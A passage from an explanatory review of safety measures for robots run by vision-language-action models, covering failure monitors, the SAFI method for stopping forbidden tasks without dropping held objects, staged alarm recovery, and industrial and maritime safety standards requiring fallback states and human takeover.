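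RoboMonitor's results are more encouraging for repair. On the real robot, which packed reels into a box, 13 of 15 attempted recoveries worked and 35 of 40 runs succeeded. But with only 18 failures to detect, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 96%, and the false alarm rate could be almost 4% even though there were none in 80 runs. On a harder set of recordings, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 94% of the time, compared with 75% for ER 2. RoboMonitor had trained on 100 labelled runs of those tasks, while ER 2 received only a few examples, so the gap is better evidence about training than about size.

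Gupta found that the best predictor of failure was how often the commands changed direction, with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.79 and 0.91 for the three models. Exceeding a speed limit was a poor predictor, with AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.69. Many failed runs consisted of smooth, physically ordinary movements that did the wrong thing. Gupta calls speed checks a blind spot on this evidence, but a speed limit also shortens the stopping distance whether or not the task is going well, which matters more in a safety layer than predicting failure.

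All three monitors mainly measure whether the robot will complete its task, so none of these detection rates applies directly to harm.

### Stopping without dropping the mug

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot still needs a safe way to stop. If the robot is holding a mug, for example, cutting power to the gripper would drop it.

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether action models could abandon a forbidden task halfway through. The original model began the task, then a version trained not to do it took over. Some training methods looked safe when the new version controlled the robot from the start, but when it took over midway, the robot still turned on a stove in every run. Other versions left the task unfinished but dropped a bottle the robot was holding.

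The paper's own method, SAFI, trains the model to hold the robot's arm still and keep its grip at any point in the forbidden task, while it continues to practise the permitted ones. The table shows results from simulated runs after a takeover, as percentages. An incident is an event such as a dropped or fallen object.

| Version of the action model | Completed the forbidden task | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
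| Original | 99.7 | 12.1 |
| Trained to make errors on the task (gradient ascent) | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Trained to return to its starting position | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| SAFI | 1.3 | 0.0 |

On two of the three task sets, SAFI still succeeded at 97% and 93% of the permitted tasks, within about two percentage points of the original model. The object the robot was holding moved an average of 3.1 cm after the takeover.

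Liu and colleagues used only tasks for which a short program that keeps the arm from moving had already passed their safety check. For those tasks, a builder with a reliable alarm could use that program as the backup instead of retraining the action model. SAFI should be more useful when nothing outside the model recognises that the task is forbidden. Neither option covers cases where staying still is dangerous, though Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn to put an object down or move away.

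A robot can also respond to an alarm in stages. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot first pauses, then makes a small movement if the alarm continues, and finally moves to a new starting position and tries again. The small movement changes the camera's view, which can clear a false alarm. A robot holding a full mug can probably pause safely, but the later stages could cause a spill, so the recovery sequence has to depend on what the robot is holding.

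### What robot safety standards cover

Safety standards deal most directly with the physical part of the problem. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that work near people, includes a fuller version of the braking rule. The required separation is the sum of the distance the person could walk, the distance the robot travels before braking, its braking distance, and allowances for measurement error. ISO added this material to the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. That standard covers only industrial uses, so it does not apply to an office humanoid.

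Kim and colleagues classify safety standards as action-level protection, which can't detect a dangerous instruction or an unsuitable object. The standards they cite date from 2011 to 2014, before developers began using large models to control robots.

The draft code for autonomous ships that guided Christensen and colleagues' design requires more than a separation distance. A ship's systems must detect when the ship leaves the conditions they were designed for, enter a predefined fallback state, and notify the crew and operator. A person must be able to take control immediately, and the navigation system can't change the voyage plan without approval. If a child entered a room meant for adults, a separation distance would only require a kitchen robot to avoid hitting the child. A rule equivalent to the ship code would require the robot to detect that the child had entered, switch to a prepared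 safe behaviour, and alert someone.
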